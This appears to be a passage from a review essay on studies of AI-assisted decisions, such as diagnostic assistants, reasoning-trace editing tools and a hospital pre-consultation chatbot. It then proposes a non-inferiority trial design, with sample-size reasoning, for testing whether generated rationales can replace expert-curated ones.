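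The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was right in 75% of the consultations with the assistant and 65% of those without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The diagnosis that doctors listed first was right in 56.4% of consultations with the assistant and 50.8% of those without it, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

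Running the assistant in the background shows how often doctors would have agreed with it anyway. The table shows how often their first diagnosis matched the assistant's. The last row and the totals for correct suggestions are calculated from the published counts, assuming that a correct first diagnosis always counted as a match when the assistant's suggestion was correct.

| | Assistant visible | Assistant hidden |
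|---|---|---|
| **Matched a right suggestion** | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| **Matched a wrong suggestion** | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| **Gave the right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion** | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |

When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors who hadn't seen it still gave the same answer 40% of the time. They and the assistant had heard the same incomplete conversation, so it's not surprising that they often made the same mistake. Counting every match with a wrong suggestion as overreliance would have greatly exaggerated the assistant's influence.

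Seeing the assistant's suggestions raised agreement with them by 18 points when they were right and by 17 points when they were wrong. This looks more like persuasion than verification, but the evidence is weak. The confidence interval for the 17-point adjusted increase runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 36.8 (p = .09). The recovery rates in the last row also suggest harm, though they are based on 20 correct diagnoses in total.

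This comparison is more complicated for a conversation than for a written case. A doctor who follows the assistant's prompts asks different questions and hears different answers, which change what the assistant suggests next. The wrong suggestions in the two conditions therefore came from different conversations, even though consultations were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest ones and to do slight harm with the easiest. But Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how often doctors failed without the assistant, which tends to exaggerate such a contrast. The trial's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

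The doctors saw diagnoses, rationales and suggested questions together, so the questions may explain some of the benefit. A doctor who asks about a missed symptom can reach the diagnosis without reading any rationale.

### Tools for inspecting and editing the reasoning

Some tools let users work directly on a model's reasoning trace instead of asking about it in a chat. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that turns the trace into a tree of topics. Users can add, change or delete steps, and Hippo pauses to ask users for information when the model has made an assumption about them. The model then writes its response from the edited trace.

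In the user study, 16 people considered ethical dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who object. Each person used Hippo for one dilemma and an editable plain-text version of the trace for another. On seven-point scales, Hippo raised ratings of control from 4.19 to 5.75, of awareness of the model's assumptions from 4.69 to 6.25, and of confidence in the decision from 5.06 to 6.06.

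The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study cannot show whether the added confidence was justified. After using Hippo, seven participants read the final response more cautiously and seven less cautiously. One of the less cautious participants trusted the response to reflect their feedback, similar to what Zheng and colleagues found with clarifying questions. Participants seldom changed a step unless Hippo prompted them to, so an edit button alone may not be enough to get people to correct errors.

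A trace edited by the user is hard to place on the range from curated to generated, because the user has become one of its authors. The response may also be based on a mistake the user introduced.

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for reading a model's reasoning traces without changing them. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides the trace into phases and summarizes each one, and users can click through to the original text. In a study with 18 people, participants understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort using either of the tool's two layouts than using the raw trace.

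The tool labels passages where the model reconsiders or abandons an approach, which an ordinary summary may leave out. Readers could use these labels as warnings, but the study used only three problems, too few to show how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers can also fully understand a mistaken line of reasoning without seeing the mistake. The labels and summaries are also generated text, so they can contain errors too.

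### A field trial with patients and specialists

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA in two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. Patients or their caregivers chatted with PreA for about three and a half minutes before the appointment. It then gave the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 people to use PreA alone, to use it with staff support or not to use it. For the last group, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

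Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes after patients had used PreA alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists rated the value of PreA's reports for coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 for the minimal reports. Having a written medical history could plausibly explain both results, whether or not the suggested diagnosis was good.

Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading a report, which leaves little time to check a diagnosis against the history. Tao and colleagues looked for uncritical copying by testing whether a program could tell the specialists' notes for PreA patients from their notes for other patients. The program did little better than chance, which they considered compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. But a doctor could accept a wrong diagnosis and still write a note that looks like any other.

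The researchers also compared the reports with the specialists' notes. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases, and disagreement across the areas compared ranged from 2.8% to 5.7%. In the remaining cases, the specialist had left the relevant part of the notes blank. When the notes included a diagnosis, it matched the report more than 90% of the time. PreA may have been right that often, or specialists may have followed it when it was wrong. Telling these apart would require a diagnosis from someone who had not seen the report.

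### Separating the rationale from the answer

The experiments and the field trial differ in what they recorded about answers and rationales.

| Study | Were some answers wrong? | Correctness of the rationale | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes | Not compared | The interface |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes, two of three | Facts always accurate | Asking questions and tailoring the response |
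| Yazan and colleagues | Yes, half of first answers | Not scored separately | Warm or neutral wording |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Errors in every AI-assisted task | False reasons on request | No effect of the rationale |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Yes, as they arose | Not scored | The whole assistant |
| Tao and colleagues | No independent diagnosis to judge by | Not scored separately from the report | The whole report |

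None of these studies compares a correct rationale with an incorrect one for the same answer. The test of warm wording comes closest to isolating a property of the rationale, but it concerns tone rather than correctness.

Randomising only the first message doesn't isolate the effect of later rationales, because participants choose whether to ask for them. Suppose 100 people receive a wrong answer. Of the 30 who ask for a reason, 15 (50%) go on to reach the right answer, compared with 14 (20%) of the 70 who don't ask. The people who asked may already have suspected a mistake, in which case their higher rate would partly reflect that suspicion. Reading the reason might even have led some of them to dismiss their suspicion and accept the wrong answer.

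Conversations over several turns are also harder to score. A chatbot may give a false reason in its second message and correct it in its fifth, so a user who decides after the third message has relied on the false reason. A single grade for the whole conversation would not distinguish that user from one who saw the correction before deciding.

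## What a test of replacement would require

A company that replaces expert-written rationales with generated ones usually wants to save money or serve more users, so the generated rationales don't have to be better as long as they aren't much worse. Testing this claim, called non-inferiority, requires deciding in advance how much worse they can acceptably be.

Let C be users' accuracy with curated rationales, G their accuracy with generated ones, and M the margin. Researchers start by assuming that the loss is unacceptable (C − G ≥ M), then test whether there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes the usual procedure for drugs. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for C − G and conclude non-inferiority only if its upper end is below M. With a margin of five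 points, an interval from −2 to 4 would establish non-inferiority but an interval from −2 to 6 would not, although neither shows a significant difference.

A recent trial of teaching materials was inconclusive. In *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records*, Zuo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 386 medical students and residents either surgical cases compiled by clinicians or versions written by Gemini 3.0 Pro. On a ten-point test afterwards, the Gemini group scored 0.335 points lower, with an interval from 1.006 lower to 0.337 higher. The difference was not significant, but the interval extended past the 0.5-point margin, so the trial did not show non-inferiority either. The scores varied more than twice as much as the researchers had expected (a standard deviation of 3.35 instead of 1.5). By their own method of calculation, they would have needed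 about 705 people per group instead of the 142 they planned for.

### Choosing the margin

A margin makes sense only if curated rationales help. Suppose they add three points to accuracy. Generated rationales that add nothing would be only three points worse, so they could pass a trial with a five-point margin. The FDA therefore limits the margin to the standard treatment's benefit over no treatment. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) describes a stricter rule of thumb, which limits the margin to half the lower end of the confidence interval for that benefit. A five-point margin would then require good evidence that curated rationales add at least ten points.

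The LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues falls well short of this. People who saw expert-written rationales were seven percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the answer, but with 20 people per group, the interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 17 points, even if every decision was independent.

A trial therefore needs a group that sees no rationale. Researchers could use it to check whether curated rationales helped and whether generated ones were better than none. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) reports that European regulators recommend such a third group wherever possible. Withholding a proven treatment in a drug trial is often unethical, but this is rarely a problem with rationales whose benefit nobody has established.

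The margin also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Five more wrong decisions per hundred might be acceptable when pricing used cars but not when diagnosing cancer.

### The design step by step

1. Researchers draw several hundred cases from real use, each with a well-established right answer. They run the system once on each case and store its first answer and rationale without correcting either.
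2. They randomly assign each participant to one of three arms: the answer alone, the answer with the generated rationale, or the answer with a curated one. Participants stay in the same arm for all their cases.
3. Participants give their own answer, see the system's answer and can then reply as often as they like. The system may keep or change its answer. In the curated arm, a person or a library supplies the reasons.
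4. Participants make a final decision, and the software records its timing and everything they had read by then.
5. Experts who don't know which arm a text comes from grade the answer and the rationale separately at each turn.

The main outcome is the accuracy of the final decision. The test must also measure agreement, recovery and time, because accuracy can stay the same while one of these gets worse. For example, if the system is right 80% of the time, a five-point gain in agreement when it is right offsets a 20-point loss in recovery when it is wrong.

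Assigning each person, rather than each decision, to an arm prevents what people learn in one arm from affecting their decisions in another. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 103 clinicians in Kenya to work either with or without GPT-4o's advice throughout the trial. Each editor should also work in only one arm. In the British tutoring trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the same tutors supervised the model in some sessions and taught alone in others, and several said they had picked up new ways of explaining from its drafts.

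### Who supplies the curated replies

Live editing resembles a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays the part of a computer system. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) traces the method to a 1971 test of a self-service airline ticket kiosk. Researchers have also used the method to study the hidden operators. A test of replacement should likewise record what the editors change and how long the editing takes.

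Editors may change very little, as in the British trial. The tutors' most common reason for editing was to adjust the pace of the conversation (44.3% of edits), and a later review found only five factual errors in the 3,617 drafts. The model had received an explanation of the right answer and of the pupil's likely misconception, so such a low error rate is not typical. If editors leave three quarters of the messages alone, participants in the two arms read mostly the same text. Non-inferiority would then show that a company could do without the editor, but not that the model writes as well as an expert writing without a draft.

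If researchers use a library instead, its size depends on the task. The tutoring platform has a prewritten hint for each wrong option, which is manageable because each question has only three. Researchers should keep a conversation in the analysis even when the library has no suitable reply to a user's message, because a company that used the library would have the same problem.

A reviewer could also check a conversation after it ends. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system interviewed simulated patients but held back individual advice until a physician had approved it. This gives the reviewer more time, but the patient can't question the reasons in the same conversation.

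### Matching the arms

Users in all three arms should see the same first answer, even when it is wrong. An expert editor who notices a mistake would normally correct it, but then the arms would differ in their answers as well as their rationales. If the editor has to defend the mistake instead, the text is no longer what an expert would write. As a compromise, editors could leave the answer as it is and describe the evidence honestly, including any weaknesses. They would also note when they would have changed the answer, so that researchers could estimate how much of an expert's value lies in correcting answers.

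Researchers can match length by giving the model and the editors the same word limit. Trimming the model's text by hand instead would turn it into a curated rationale. They can match delay by having the software hold back each generated reply for about as long as an edited one takes. Both arms are then slower than a real chatbot, so a small extra group should see generated replies at normal speed.

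### How many people it takes

Suppose that users are right 70% of the time with either kind of rationale, and the margin is five points. The test has a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, which corresponds to 1.96 on the normal curve, and an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority, which corresponds to 0.84. The number of independent decisions per arm is

n = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,317.

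Decisions by the same person tend to be correlated, since some people are more careful or knowledgeable than others. If each person makes m decisions with a correlation of ρ, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. With ten decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each arm then needs about 2,500 decisions from 250 people, and three arms need 750 people.

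| Change to the assumptions | People per arm |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| 20 decisions per person instead of ten | 191 |
| 90% chance of success instead of 80% | 335 |
| Margin of 2.5 points instead of five | 1,001 |
| Generated rationales really 2.5 points better | 108 |
| Generated rationales really 2.5 points worse | 1,023 |

The last row is the most troubling because a trial with 250 people per arm would probably be inconclusive even if the true loss were 2.5 points, which is well within the margin. Axelsson notes that many statisticians recommend a 90% chance of success for non-inferiority trials, and that researchers often present inconclusive results as favourable. Registering the margin, sample size and analysis in advance makes it harder to misrepresent results in this way.

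Each additional decision from the same person adds less information. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, no number of them gives more information than ten independent decisions. The calculation also assumes a large set of cases. If all 250 people judged the same ten cases, the trial would test only ten first rationales, however precisely it measured their effects.

Live editing would take up much of the budget. If an editor spent five minutes on each conversation, the curated arm alone would require more than 200 hours of expert time.

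### Combinations that seldom occur

Suppose a wrong answer comes with a convincing rationale in 2% of cases. An arm with 2,500 decisions would include only 50 such cases. The margin of error on a difference in recovery between two arms would be about 20 percentage points, so even a large effect could go unnoticed.

Researchers can oversample these cases without altering the model's output, as Cohen and colleagues did with wrong answers. If these cases make up 20% of the sample, each arm has 500 such decisions, and the margin of error for them falls to about six points. To estimate overall accuracy, researchers then weight these cases back to 2%. That estimate is somewhat less precise because fewer decisions come from ordinary cases, so restoring the precision takes about 3,000 decisions per arm instead of 2,500.

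Finding the cases would take the most work. A set of 500 cases would need 100 of this kind, and if they make up 2% of all cases, experts would have to screen about 5,000 to find them. Researchers should sort the cases by the model's own first answer and rationale and use the same sorting in every arm. If they sorted the curated arm by its edited rationales, they would be comparing the arms on different cases.

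Oversampling can't always compensate for rare outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues report a later estimate that their trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. Experts rated 42 of 1,000 outputs linked to the system's most serious alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but the trial found no significant difference in harm to patients. The researchers warn against taking that result as evidence that care is equally safe with and without the system.

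The frequencies also have to come from real conversations. *Medical chatbots* (2026), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, discusses a trial whose organisers had picked chatbots that recognised nearly every medical situation when given the full details. In the trial, people playing patients had to supply the details themselves. An audit that gives a model complete cases can therefore miss errors that arise when users leave something out.

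### When the user affects the next rationale

Comparing final accuracy between the arms needs no special statistics, because participants were randomly assigned to them. It is harder to estimate the effect of a correct or incorrect rationale at a later turn, because the user's earlier messages helped shape that rationale.

Imagine that 200 people receive the same wrong answer, half with a visibly flawed rationale and half with a coherent one.

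| First rationale | Asked a question and recovered | Didn't ask and recovered | Total recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly flawed | 30 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 34 of 100 |
| Coherent | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18 of 100 |

The visible flaw raised recovery by 16 percentage points because it led more people to ask. But in both groups, half of those who asked recovered, as did a tenth of those who didn't, so an analyst who adjusted for asking would conclude that the first rationale made no difference.

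Medical researchers have the same problem with treatments that change over time. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV. Doctors used to start treatment when a patient's count of certain immune cells fell below a threshold, and the treatment then raised the count, which affected later decisions. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, discuss a common remedy: weighting people by the inverse of their probability of receiving the treatment they got, given their history. For conversations, this would mean estimating how likely each user was to get a correct rationale at each turn.

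The remedy works only if the researchers have measured everything that affects both the later rationale and the decision. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods*, a reanalysis of a cancer-drug trial, calls this assumption strong and untestable. In a conversation, an unmeasured factor could be a suspicion that the user never states. Randomising again at each turn is more reliable. When a user asks a question, the software could randomly show either the model's reply or an edited version of it. This would have to be a separate experiment because it mixes the arms.

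### Careless participants and graders who disagree

Schumi and Wittes point out that carelessness makes non-inferiority easier to show, because it tends to make groups look alike. If 30% of participants never read the rationales, a true loss of seven points among the others shrinks to 4.9 points overall, just inside the margin. Paying participants for correct decisions and recording their reading time would help. Excluding careless participants afterwards is risky, since a dull or confusing rationale may have made them stop reading. The arm without rationales is a further check, because curated rationales won't beat the bare answer if nobody reads them.

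Random errors in grading have a similar effect. If graders mark 10% of right decisions as wrong and 10% of wrong ones as right, a true loss of six points appears as 4.8. Using cases with an established answer avoids these errors for the main outcome, but somebody still has to grade the rationales. Even graders who don't know which group is which can favour the new treatment by giving everyone similar scores, according to *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials*.

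Agreement between raters can be very poor. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), mostly Korean raters marked whether texts contained an unsupported claim, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.018). Working in a second language may explain part of this, since the best agreement (0.583) was between two raters who judged the English material. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) compared replies for a training program for child-helpline volunteers. Model-written replies averaged 6.30 and human-written ones 6.28, but raters agreed so little that the estimated probability of non-inferiority was only 0.70.

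Agweyu and colleagues had two physicians independently judge each possible treatment failure and a third settle disagreements. Doing this for every turn of 5,000 conversations would be very expensive. But the first generated rationale needs grading only once per case, and grading a random sample of later turns may be enough.

Language models are a poor substitute for the graders, as they were for readers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with those of specialists (−0.20). Using a model as the judge would be especially misleading if it had also written the generated rationales. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes how to calculate the number of human ratings still needed when model ratings supplement them, but keeps expert ratings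 as the standard for judgements about safety.

### A model that changes before the results appear

The trial in Kenya used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call the results a "temporal benchmark". By the time the British tutoring trial was published, its organisers were recommending a newer model than the one they had tested.

Researchers should keep one version of the model throughout a trial, because a change halfway through would mix results from two systems. When a new version appears, they can audit its answers and rationales to find how often each type of error occurs, then apply the effects measured in the trial to those frequencies. This is much cheaper than another trial, but it assumes that the new version's errors are as easy to spot as earlier errors of the same broad type. A small trial with the new version could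 check this.

Testing every new version against the same stored cases and curated rationales prevents a gradual decline that Schumi and Wittes call "technocreep". If each version were compared only with its predecessor, three successive versions could each lose four points and pass with a five-point margin, but the third would be 12 points worse than the curated rationales.

### Planting errors and waiting for them

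Researchers have more control over errors they plant, but the model's own errors are more realistic. They can get both benefits by starting with flawed rationales found in an audit. An expert corrects only the flaw in each rationale, and researchers randomly assign each participant to see the original or the corrected text. The case and the answer stay the same, so any difference in decisions comes from an error that the model really made. Researchers then need to plant only errors that are too rare to collect, such as a dangerous drug dose that appears once in 10,000 replies.

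Where real errors of a given type are common enough, researchers can also plant similar ones and compare the effects. If the planted errors mislead people about as often as the real ones, this supports applying the findings of earlier experiments to generated rationales. If they mislead people much less often, those experiments may have underestimated the harm. The comparison should use different participants, because people who have just seen a series of planted errors may read the next rationale more suspiciously than an ordinary user would.
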